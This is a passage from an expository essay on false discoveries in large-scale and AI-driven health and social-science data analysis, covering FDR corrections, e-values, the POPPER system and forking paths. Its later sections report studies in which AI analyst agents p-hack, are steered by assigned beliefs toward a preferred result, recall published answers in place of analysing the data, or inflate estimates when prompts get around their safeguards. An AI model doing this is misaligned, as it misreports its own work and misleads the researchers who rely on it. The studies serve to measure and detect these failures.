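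### Estimating the share of false findings from published p-values

Nobody can look up R for a field. In *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, Jager and Leek (2013) tried to get around this by estimating the false positive rate from 5,322 p-values in the abstracts of five leading journals. Significant p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 when there is no effect, and cluster near zero when there is one. Jager and Leek fitted a mixture of these two patterns and estimated that 14% of the significant results were false positives. Their estimate for the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, which publishes many observational studies, was 11%.

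In *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, Schimmack and Bartoš (2023) fixed some of the faults critics had found in the method. They used only clinical trials, took one p-value from each abstract, and estimated an upper limit on the share of false positives instead of the share itself. The limit depends on the percentage of all tests that are significant. If 30% are, at most 12% of the significant results can be false. In the food search, where 5.45% were significant, the limit is 91%, almost exactly the true share. For the trials, after correcting for the journals' preference for positive results, they estimated the limit at 13% (8% to 21%).

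These estimates are good evidence against the claim that most findings in leading medical journals are flukes, but much weaker evidence about automated search. Researchers had reasons for testing the hypotheses in those journals, so R was probably far higher than 0.01. The estimates also define a false positive as a result for which the null hypothesis is true. If inactive people drink more juice, juice and diabetes are associated, and the finding counts as a true positive even if juice is harmless. The 11% for epidemiology is therefore not an estimate of how often the field's causal claims are wrong.

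### What large numbers of findings look like

Researchers were producing findings on a large scale well before language models could help them. In *Is everything we eat associated with cancer?*, Schoenfeld and Ioannidis (2013) took 50 common ingredients from random cookbook recipes and searched for studies linking each one to cancer. According to results quoted on the blog Science-Based Medicine, 40 of the ingredients had been studied for such a link, and of 264 separate assessments, 103 concluded that the food raised the risk and 88 that it lowered it.

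Most ingredients may affect cancer a little, but Ioannidis had already described another possibility in 2005. If no nutrient affected a certain tumour, yet the literature linked 60 nutrients to it with risk ratios of 1.2 to 1.4, those ratios would measure only the field's bias.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers from the previous decade that used NHANES, the free US health survey, to link a single factor to a single condition. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 by 9 October. Many used only part of the available data without saying why. For example, two papers linked the same blood marker of inflammation to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although data were available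 for 1999–2020.

Some papers repeat one another almost completely. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, identified 411 NHANES papers that covered only 156 combinations of exposure and outcome. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled. Repetitive papers can draw attention away from better work. One careful analysis found that the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. It had two citations, while three simpler papers that reported the link had 30 in total.

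The pattern extends beyond NHANES. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) covers 36 health data sources. Publications using nine of them, including UK Biobank, had risen well above the earlier trend. These nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,600 more than a forecast based on data from 2014 to 2022.

AI has made this kind of research much easier, but nobody knows what share of the surge it caused. The timing fits, since NHANES papers began to increase sharply after language models became widely available in late 2022. Maupin and colleagues also used language models to rewrite published papers into three new ones with altered numbers, in about two hours each, and standard plagiarism software did not flag them. But none of these studies measured how many of the published papers involved AI, and there are other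 explanations. Free software packages already fetch and analyse NHANES data, and paper mills (companies that sell manuscripts to academics who need publications) can reuse a template without a language model. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell paper mills from individuals using AI, and that some of the growth is legitimate because UK Biobank has released new data. The surge also reached different datasets in different years, which suggests that people were discovering them one after another.

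### Controlling the false discovery rate

The standard remedy for a large search is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The crudest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000005 for 10,000 tests. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it also discards many true ones.

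A researcher who can tolerate a few errors might prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings declared positive. To do this, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests and a target of 5%, it compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/m, the next with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value at or below its limit and declares that test and all tests with smaller p-values positive.

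For example, suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.30. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last to meet its limit, so the first three tests count as findings, although four had p below 0.05.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Under Benjamini-Yekutieli, a stricter version, it holds for any relationship between the tests, which suits a survey where the same people supply all the measurements. This version divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For five tests that sum is about 2.28, and only the result with a p-value of 0.001 remains significant.

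Suchak and colleagues applied the stricter version to 28 papers that each linked depression to a single factor. Thirteen associations passed, including those with dietary vitamin C and blood cadmium. Adherence to a Mediterranean diet and serum vitamin D were among those that failed. An association that failed may still be real, but the evidence for it is too weak when all 28 are considered together.

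### When nobody knows how many tests were run

The result for depression depends heavily on using 28 as the number of hypotheses. Suchak and colleagues used 28 because they had found that many papers, and they say they could not identify the true number. All 28 p-values pass the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because the largest is 0.044 and the limit for the largest p-value in any set is always 0.05. When journals publish only significant results, a correction that counts only published results may therefore have no effect.

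Recent NHANES surveys cover more than 700 variables. If somebody tests 700 factors against depression and none is really related to it, about 35 will still have p below 0.05. If 35 separate papers report these results, each paper appears to contain only one test, and a reviewer who collects all 35 and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at the 5% level will pass every one. A valid correction would have to include the other 665 results, which may have been deleted.

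Repeated tests on the same data can multiply false findings even when different people run them. In *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020) describe a researcher who tests two relationships, gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04, corrects for two tests and reports only the first as a finding. If two researchers had each run one of the tests, both results would have counted as findings. Thompson and colleagues argue that neither a delay nor a change of researcher justifies dropping the correction, since otherwise people could avoid it by waiting or by asking a friend to run the next test.

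Thompson and colleagues consider ways to correct for multiple tests as the tests arrive. In α-spending, each new test gets half of what remains of a total error budget of 0.05, so the first threshold is 0.025 and the tenth is about 0.00005. This limits false positives, but later researchers face stricter thresholds, and somebody has to keep a public count of every test, including those that find nothing. Thompson and colleagues conclude that a field cannot fully have all of open access, an incentive to share data, and a stable rate of false positives. An AI analyst could log its own tests with almost no effort, which would improve on human habits, but its log can't include the tests of everyone else who has downloaded the same file.

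When one team runs the whole search and publishes everything, readers know how many associations were tested. In *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk*, Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai (2026) tested 619 exposures against 305 bodily measurements in NHANES. After they dropped pairs with too little data, 123,774 associations remained, of which 15,386 passed the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction at 5% and 5,674 passed Bonferroni. Of the associations that passed Bonferroni, 41% also had p below 0.05 in more than one of the separate survey waves, compared with 0.8% of those that passed neither correction. Publishing the results together is much more informative than publishing them in thousands of separate papers would be, because readers can see where each association ranks among all the others.

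### Betting against the null hypothesis

An AI analyst that investigates one hypothesis creates a similar problem if it keeps running tests until one is significant. With independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, it has a better than even chance of a false positive by the fourteenth test. Correcting for this with p-values requires deciding in advance how many tests to run.

With a betting e-value, the analyst can make decisions as the analysis proceeds. The e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. You can think of it as the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. It is unrelated to the confounding E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be.

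For example, suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair. A gambler starts with $1 and bets half of their money on heads before each toss, so heads multiplies the money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.5. If the coin is fair, these average out to 1, so the gambler should expect no profit. Eight heads in a row would turn the $1 into more than $25, which is good evidence that the coin is not fair. In any game of this kind, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The gambler can therefore stop at any time, and reaching $20 is still evidence against the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

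Most statistical software produces p-values, but a simple formula converts them:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here κ is any number between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes beforehand. If κ is 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5 ÷ √p. A p-value of 0.25 then gives an e-value of 1, so the gambler breaks even, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5, so the gambler loses half the money. A p-value of 0.05 gives only 2.2. An e-value of 20 from a single test would require a p-value of about 0.0006. The analyst accepts this stricter requirement in exchange for being free to stop at any time.

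### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER around this idea. They named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientists make progress by trying to refute hypotheses. A person gives the system a broad claim, such as that a certain gene regulates a certain immune signal, and language-model agents then work through the following steps:

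1. A design agent proposes a sub-hypothesis, a specific prediction that the available data can test. It sees the names of the columns in each dataset but not the data.
2. Another model checks whether the prediction is relevant. If the broad claim is false, the specific one should be false too, and the system discards proposals that don't meet this standard.
3. An execution agent writes and runs code to test the prediction, and reports a p-value.
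4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the previous total.
5. If the total has reached 1/α, the system declares the claim supported and stops. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed maximum.

Suppose the claim is that fruit juice is linked to poor control of blood sugar, and α is 0.05, so the total has to reach 20. The tests might go like this, with κ at 0.5:

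| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES: do juice drinkers have higher long-term blood sugar? | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| UK Biobank: do juice drinkers develop more diabetes? | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 |
| A short feeding trial: does juice raise fasting blood sugar? | 0.0625 | 2 | 25 |

The third test is not significant by itself, but it takes the total past 20, so the system stops. If its p-value had been 1, the total would have fallen to 6.25 and the system would have needed a fourth test.

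Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published hypotheses from six fields and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which destroys any relationship between them. With α at 0.1, POPPER wrongly supported 8% to 10% of these, about as intended, and supported 58% to 64% of the hypotheses they counted as true. Combining the p-values with the older Fisher's method instead gave false-positive rates of 17% to 31%. Nine computational biologists who had doctorates or were working towards them did about as well as POPPER on one set of gene hypotheses but took almost ten times as long. With only nine people, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

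The guarantee rests on three assumptions, the first being that if the broad claim is false, every sub-hypothesis is false. This is why the relevance check matters. Without it, the false-positive rate on the gene hypotheses rose to 30% or more. The check is imperfect, since the model rated 85% of a sample of proposals as strongly implied by the broad claim, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

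Each e-value must also be valid given all the information the agents already have. If two tests use the same people and closely related measurements, a fluke in the first will probably recur in the second, and multiplying their e-values counts it twice. The agents' training must also be independent of the data, which is doubtful for famous public datasets. A model trained on hundreds of NHANES papers may be able to predict which columns are correlated before it analyzes the data.

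The last assumption, that the decision to stop depends only on evidence already seen, is easy to satisfy in software.

All of this assumes that the execution agent can produce a valid p-value. Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model that Huang and colleagues tried, wrongly supported 78% of the false hypotheses in one set. Newer models still make such mistakes. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks and gives an example in which GPT-5.4 detected outliers in the data, ran an ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported a false discovery. The code ran without errors, so a check for execution errors alone would have missed the mistake.

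POPPER also controls errors for one hypothesis at a time. With α at 0.05, it could still support up to 495 of the 9,900 unrelated pairs in the food search. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as a tendency to draw orange cats. Without any correction, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false.

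The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg (e-BH) reduced the false discovery rate to about the 10% target but lost roughly a third of the true discoveries. To report 50 findings from 10,000 hypotheses at a 5% target, it would require an e-value of at least 4,000 for each finding. It normally requires the number of hypotheses, or an upper limit on it, in advance. Madras and colleagues developed a variant that can use the final count instead, provided the search receives only a coarse summary of the evidence so far. Even then, the system can count only the hypotheses it tested itself.

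### Real associations that are not causes

When Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns, they removed confounding along with every other relationship. Confounding remains in real health data, so even a null hypothesis about an unimportant pair of variables is usually false. In *Clustered Environments and Randomized Genes*, Davey Smith, Lawlor and colleagues (2007) tested all 4,560 pairs of 96 characteristics of 4,286 older British women, including their habits, social circumstances and blood measurements. If the characteristics had been unrelated, about 228 pairs would have had p below 0.05, but 2,447 (54%) did. When they compared 23 genetic variants with the same characteristics, 120 of 2,208 pairs were significant, close to the 110 expected by chance.

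Most of the significant correlations were weak, with a median of 0.08, but in a large sample even weaker ones are statistically significant. Among 500,000 people, the number in UK Biobank, a correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about one in a trillion, although one variable accounts for only 0.01% of the variation in the other. No correction for multiple testing will remove this correlation, because it is not due to chance. Adjusting for confounders, however, can reverse an association. In the NHANES atlas, Patel and colleagues found that people with more cadmium in their blood tended to be heavier, but after adjusting for age, sex, income and other factors, they tended to be lighter. Both associations exist in the data, but neither shows how cadmium affects body weight.

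The same problem affects POPPER's first assumption. Even if juice does not cause diabetes, juice drinkers and other people could have different rates of diabetes, because juice drinkers may exercise less. The first two tests in the table could then succeed even though juice is harmless, and running more tests on similar data would only raise the total.

Suppose that in the food search 100 of the 10,000 pairs are causal and another 5,000 are associated only through confounding. With a large enough sample, the AI analyst will detect all 5,100. If it controls the false discovery rate at 5%, about 95% of its findings will be real associations, but only about 2% will be causal.

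## Forking paths when the analyst is an AI

Corrections for multiple testing depend on the number of tests run, but even an accurate count can mislead. Suppose an AI analyst plots diabetes against juice drinking for men and women separately, sees a wider gap among the women, and tests only the women. It runs one test and gets a p-value of 0.04. But it would have tested the men if the wider gap had appeared among them. If juice has no effect on anyone, an analyst who works this way gets p below 0.05 about 9.8% of the time, nearly twice the nominal 5%. With four groups to choose from, such as younger and older men and women, the figure is about 19%.

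### Gelman and Loken's argument

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, described this problem in psychology and named it after a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A p-value describes what would happen over many repeats of the study if there were no effect.
2. It therefore depends on what the researcher would have done in each of those repeats, including the ones where the data came out differently.
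3. A single scientific hypothesis usually fits many statistical ones. "Juice causes diabetes" could show up as a difference among women, among men, or only among people who drink a lot.
4. Researchers who have not fixed their choices beforehand make them after seeing the data, and the data affect which choice looks sensible.
5. So even if there is no effect, the data will often suggest some reasonable analysis with p below 0.05, and the researcher will run that one. The rate of false positives is above 5%, although each study contains only one test.

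In their example, Democrats and Republicans take a short mathematics test with questions about either health care or the military. The theory is that the context affects how well each party's supporters do. The researcher can explain a pattern that appears only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one that appears only among women by saying that women may be more sensitive to context.

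*Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, quotes an objection from Michael Wiebe, an economics student, that this is ordinary multiple testing, in which a researcher runs many regressions and reports the significant ones. He has a point about the error rate, because an analyst who tests both men and women and reports whichever result is significant also gets a false positive 9.8% of the time. But that analyst knows about both tests and can correct for them, while the analyst who looked at a plot and ran a single test doesn't see that a correction is needed.

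Steps 1 and 2 follow from the definition of a p-value, so the dispute is mostly about step 4. Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy had reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink shirts. When Gelman criticised the study, they replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis based on earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this. But Beall and Tracy defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days. Another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. If the first comparison had failed, Beall and Tracy could just as easily have defended the second as standard practice. A pattern in red or pink alone would also have fit their theory.

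Researchers can insist that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken ask why, in that case, they did not preregister the analysis by publishing their plan before seeing the data. A better defense is that a paper should report what the researchers found, not just what they expected. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to this but point out that the p-value then loses its usual meaning.

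We can conclude from the argument that these p-values are too small, but not by how much. Gelman and Loken expect little harm when effects and samples are large and measurements are accurate. UK Biobank's samples are large, so chance is a minor worry there. Forking paths still matter there because each set of adjustments leaves a different amount of confounding, and an analyst can stop at whichever set gives a plausible answer.

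### P-hacking, fraud and error

An analyst can take a forking path without being dishonest or incompetent. P-hacking, by contrast, means trying several analyses and reporting only the one that gives the result the analyst wanted. To p-hack, the juice analyst would test the men, the women and every age group, then report only the result for the women.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people contained any interesting patterns. The agent tested every pair of variables and reported the strongest link, which was between more education and fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. Even ten variables would make 45 pairs, and if those pairs were all unrelated, at least one p-value that small would appear by chance more often than not. The agent disclosed that it had tested every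 pair, so a reader can discount the result.

Inventing the women's diagnoses would be fraud, and an error would be something like treating the survey code 99, which means "no answer", as 99 glasses of juice. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports that all 13 language models tested could help people commit academic fraud or produce junk science, though the Claude models resisted most. Better refusals would not help with forking paths, which can arise without anyone asking for anything improper.

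*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) argues that reliable analysis needs both intelligence and integrity, and treats flexible analysis choices as mainly a problem of integrity. That fits p-hacking well, but not the competent, honest researchers Gelman and Loken describe.

Rerunning the code can expose an error, and a complete log can expose fraud or p-hacking. But both checks can miss a forking path, because the log may contain only one test that was run correctly.

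Anyone can rerun an AI analyst on different data to see what it would have done, which is impossible with human researchers. A reviewer can shuffle the diabetes diagnoses among the participants, give the agent the scrambled data, and see which group it tests and what p-value it reports. The share of positive results over a few hundred scrambled datasets estimates the agent's false-positive rate for that task, including the effect of forking paths. Like Huang and colleagues' test of POPPER on shuffled columns, this check measures only false positives due to chance.

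### Human teams with the same data

Many-analyst studies test step 3 of the argument by giving independent teams the same data and the same question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites two of the best known. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams study whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and the teams' estimates varied substantially.

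These studies can't show whether a team's choices depended on the data, since each team saw only one dataset. But they confirm that analysts can take different reasonable paths on the same question and reach different answers.

It is less clear whether researchers' beliefs influence which path they take. Bertran and colleagues note that analysts' prior beliefs were not strongly associated with their results in either study. Yet Borjas and Breznau (2026) found that researchers who opposed immigration tended to conclude that it reduces support for welfare, while those in favour tended to conclude the opposite. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) puts the average gap between the two groups at 0.028 across 42 teams, meaning that their estimates of the change in welfare support differed by 2.8 percentage points for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the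 population. Both findings can be true, because beliefs might explain little of the variation between individual teams and still shift each group's average.

### Nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets

Studies of this kind with human analysts take months or years to organise. Bertran and colleagues used AI agents instead and ran 4,946 analyses across three datasets. The first was the red-card data, the second came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and the third was a long-running US election survey. The agents used the survey to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely. The researchers specified the estimand for each question, so the agents could not disagree simply by estimating different things.

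The study used four language models and gave each agent one of five personas. An AI auditor then read the full transcript of each run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong estimand or other serious faults. Overall, 3,303 runs (67%) passed.

| Persona | What the instructions conveyed | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | No view | 23% |
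| Enthusiastic | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Support-seeking | Search for the most favourable defensible analysis | 53% |
| Strongly support-seeking | The same, with more pressure and no disclosure | 57% |

Agents with the same data and estimand often reached opposite conclusions. In the election survey, even the runs that passed the audit disagreed about the direction of the effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis also depended on the agent's persona. It differed between the sceptical and the strongly support-seeking agents by 34 percentage points for the election survey and by 66 points for the programming trial. The programming trial was randomised, so randomisation did not prevent the persona from affecting the conclusions.

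These figures compare a sceptic with an agent told to p-hack. The sceptical and enthusiastic agents, which differed only in what they were told to expect, gave fairly similar results. The audit removed many of the worst runs and narrowed, but did not eliminate, the differences between personas. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own model's runs and 48% of Qwen3 Coder's, and the study can't show how much of that difference reflects the quality of the runs.

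Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the written method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own. For that analysis, at least, the choices the team had left unwritten had little effect on the estimate.

### Agents with opposing views

Miao and colleagues tested whether a belief alone could influence an AI analyst. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. The coffee data came from NHANES.

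Each question had two personas with opposing views, each a short paragraph paraphrasing a position from the literature. Both personas included an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither included an instruction to reach a particular result. Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models per round with all earlier results available to it. After the last round, it chose one of the 100 models as its finding. Twenty agents ran with each persona on each of the four questions, producing 160 reports. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, for a total under $300.

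On all four questions, the reports leaned towards the assigned view. Agents with the pro-coffee persona reported more favourable effects of coffee than agents with the anti-coffee persona, even though both used the same survey. On immigration, the gap between the two sets of agents was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between the human camps. That percentage doesn't measure how biased an AI analyst is by default, because the size of the gap might depend on how strongly the personas were worded.

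The agents differed much more in how certain their results looked. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 count as significant. The average z-statistics of the two sets of agents differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human camps.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which breaks any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two personas still produced opposing results, with a gap of 0.008. Shuffling so few units leaves some accidental correlations, and each agent had 100 attempts to find them. But the gap in the real data was more than twice as large, so the rest of it probably depended on patterns that the shuffling removed, which could be real effects or confounding.

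### Why reviewers passed both sides

A different AI model reviewed the 160 reports for methodological errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and 137 (86%) passed. The results above come from those 137. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed a sample of 40, three to each report, without knowing that an AI had written them. In 31 of the 40 (78%), at least two of the three found no major error. Reports from both personas passed.

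The pass rates are less reassuring than they look. Before the review, another AI agent had checked each analysis for faults and repaired some of them. The reviewers, human and AI, saw a structured summary of the method but not the code, which is about what readers of a published paper see. The reviewers also often disagreed. The AI's verdict matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, but chance alone would produce about 25 matches if each side passed about three-quarters of the reports.

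So the reviews are weak evidence that each analysis was sound, but better evidence that an expert who reads only the final report has little chance of noticing that a persona influenced it. To deal with this, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the results of analyses someone could reasonably have run.

### How two agents drifted apart

The agents logged everything, so Miao and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. In the first round, the two personas produced nearly identical results on every question. The gap widened over the next nine rounds, and again when the agents chose which result to report. Miao and colleagues call these stages exploration and selection, and both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

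Two agents working on the immigration question each began with a simple regression that pooled all the countries, and both found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration persona described the estimates as "consistently negative" and treated them as a finding. The agent with the pro-immigration persona wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to add country fixed effects, which remove stable differences between countries and leave only changes over time.

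The second agent's objection was sound, because countries with many immigrants differ from others in many ways. Its fix, adding country fixed effects, did not generally favour the result its persona preferred. Across the thousands of analyses the agents logged, models with country fixed effects were somewhat less likely to give a positive result. The bias was in when each agent raised the objection. Both had the same reason to doubt the first estimate, but only the agent whose persona conflicted with that estimate acted on it.

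Other choices did favour one side. Agents could measure immigration by its stock, the number of immigrants living in a country, or by its flow, the number arriving. Analyses that used stocks mostly gave negative results, and those that used flows were much more likely to give positive ones. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration ones. Either measure is defensible, so a reader who saw only one report would have no reason to object to its choice.

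By the end of the tenth round, each agent had 100 results to choose from. Choosing from that many can by itself heavily bias the reported result. If the 100 estimates were independent and the true effect were zero, the highest would on average be 2.5 standard errors above zero, with a p-value of about 0.01. Estimates from the same data are strongly correlated, so the highest would be lower on average. Even so, in all four experiments the reported result was closer to the persona's view than the average result from the last round was.

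These logs also provide direct evidence for step 4 of Gelman and Loken's argument, because they show that the agents' choices depended on results they had already seen. Many-analyst studies of people can rarely show this. But each agent had run 100 models, so the final reports resemble p-hacking more than a single honest test, even though nobody had asked the agents to p-hack.

### Is a belief enough to steer the result?

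Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a Stanford technical report based on 640 sessions with AI coding agents. They varied the instructions, from neutral ones to explicit pressure for a particular kind of result. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, neutral instructions and hints about the preferred direction shifted the estimates only modestly, but explicit instructions that got around the models' safeguards could make the agents inflate their estimates, as in p-hacking.

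That agrees with Bertran and colleagues, who found little difference between sceptical and enthusiastic agents. But Miao and colleagues found that belief alone produced clear differences.

The persona gap remained similar when Miao and colleagues prescribed the exact quantity to estimate. So although the fixed estimand in Bertran and colleagues' study left their agents fewer choices, it probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. The gap also remained when Miao and colleagues switched from Claude Code to OpenAI's Codex, so a peculiarity of one agent is an unlikely explanation too.

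The number of rounds is a more likely explanation. Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 models and choose one, and their personas also hardly differed in the first round. An agent that runs a sensible analysis and stops may therefore be fairly resistant to a hint about the expected answer. If the agent keeps going, the same hint has many more chances to influence the result. None of the three studies tested this by giving the same personas different numbers of rounds, which would be cheap at $1.68 a run.

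If the explanation is right, ordinary use is riskier than the modest effects in the other two studies suggest. People rarely accept an AI analyst's first answer. A researcher who believes juice is harmful and asks for another specification whenever the result looks weak supplies both the belief and the extra rounds without asking for p-hacking.

### When AI analysts agree more than people do

AI analysts sometimes produce a narrower range of answers than people. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) repeated a finance study, replacing its 164 human teams with 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, each given the same instructions as the teams. The task was to test six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock-index futures. Each hypothesis stated that some feature of the market, such as its efficiency, had not changed over time.

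They conclude that the AI's estimates were much less spread out, but this is only partly true of the estimates that the agents and teams reported. The table gives the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) in percentage points of change per year.

| Feature of the market | AI, reported | Human, reported | AI, mapped | Human, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 28.2 |
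| Bid-ask spread | 8.4 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 354.1 |
| Clients' share of volume | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Clients' bid-ask spread | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 15.4 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 60,228 |

The reported AI estimates were tighter than the human ones on three hypotheses, equally spread on one, and wider on two. They were tighter on all six only after Huang, Menkveld and Yu replaced each analysis's estimate with the one from the nearest path on a common menu of choices. This increased the human spread on every hypothesis, sometimes enormously. For the bid-ask spread, Huang, Menkveld and Yu suggest that teams may have tuned their treatment of outliers to remove extreme estimates, and the menu would not capture that tuning.

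The mapping also hid some variation among the AI runs. The middle half of the mapped AI estimates for clients' use of market orders were identical, but the middle half of the reported estimates spanned four percentage points, and the top tenth of the reported estimates were increases of 120% a year or more. The agents must have differed in ways that the menu doesn't record, possibly including coding mistakes.

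The evidence on analytical choices is much clearer. For market efficiency, all 158 AI runs used the same type of trend model, compared with 36% of the human teams. No AI run trimmed or capped outliers, as 34% of the teams did, or removed the opening and closing periods of the trading day, as 24% did. Earlier OpenAI models made similar choices. Huang, Menkveld and Yu tested no other company's models, so these choices may be specific to OpenAI's models.

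Shared habits can make estimates agree without making them accurate. On the mapped paths, the median AI estimate was a 3.5% annual rise in market efficiency, while the median human estimate was a 4.8% fall. The difference came mostly from the trend model. Restricting the comparison to the best human teams changed little, though only eight teams met the quality criteria.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu define an "AI error" as a departure from what the human teams did, and take no position on who was right. In one case, though, they think the AI's method was better. The AI runs avoided a mistake that many human teams made, which was to average daily percentage changes and scale the result up to a year. This biases the estimate downwards.

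A fixed habit also keeps the p-value closer to its stated meaning, because an analyst who would choose the same trend model regardless of the data has no forking path at that point. All 158 runs in the finance study used the same data, so the study can't show whether the AI's habits are fixed in this sense.

Runs of the same model are not independent opinions. If a model habitually adjusts for body weight in the juice cohort, a hundred runs give only one opinion on whether to do so. Runs can also agree because the model remembers published results. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recalled the red-card results instead of analysing the data.

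Other AI agents have disagreed more on questions like these. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) cites a study by Gao and Xiao in which agents tested the same hypotheses about market quality on the same New York Stock Exchange data and got different results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a pilot based on the same human finance project, in which the agents again disagreed, mostly over the same choices that divide human researchers. Review by other AI agents did not remove the disagreement. Some of the agents' results did converge, but apparently because the agents imitated examples of good papers without evaluating the alternatives. Agreement produced by imitation adds no evidence beyond the examples themselves.

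## Measuring how far a result depends on the analysis chosen

A reader who sees one analysis can't tell whether another defensible one would have given the same answer. Analysis-space uncertainty is how much the answer would change from one defensible analysis to another, and ordinary confidence intervals don't include it. Researchers were measuring it before AI analysts existed, by running many analyses of the same data and seeing how much the results varied.

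### Three older tools

Vibration of effects is the variation in a result as the analyst adds or removes adjustment variables. Klau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty*, measured it for death rates in NHANES. They kept age and sex in every model and made 13 other variables optional, which gave 2¹³ = 8,192 possible models. Each model produced a hazard ratio, which compares how fast people in two groups are dying. They summarised the variation by dividing the 99th percentile of the hazard ratios by the 1st. An association shows a "Janus pattern" if some models give a significant increase in risk and others a significant decrease.

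Multiverse analysis originally varied how researchers prepared their data for testing. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, point out that researchers must decide which people to exclude and how to code answers before they can test anything. Each combination of these choices turns the same raw data into a different dataset, and a multiverse analysis runs the test on all of them. Their example, a study of women's fertility and political attitudes, had between 120 and 210 versions. According to Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, later multiverses have contained thousands to billions.

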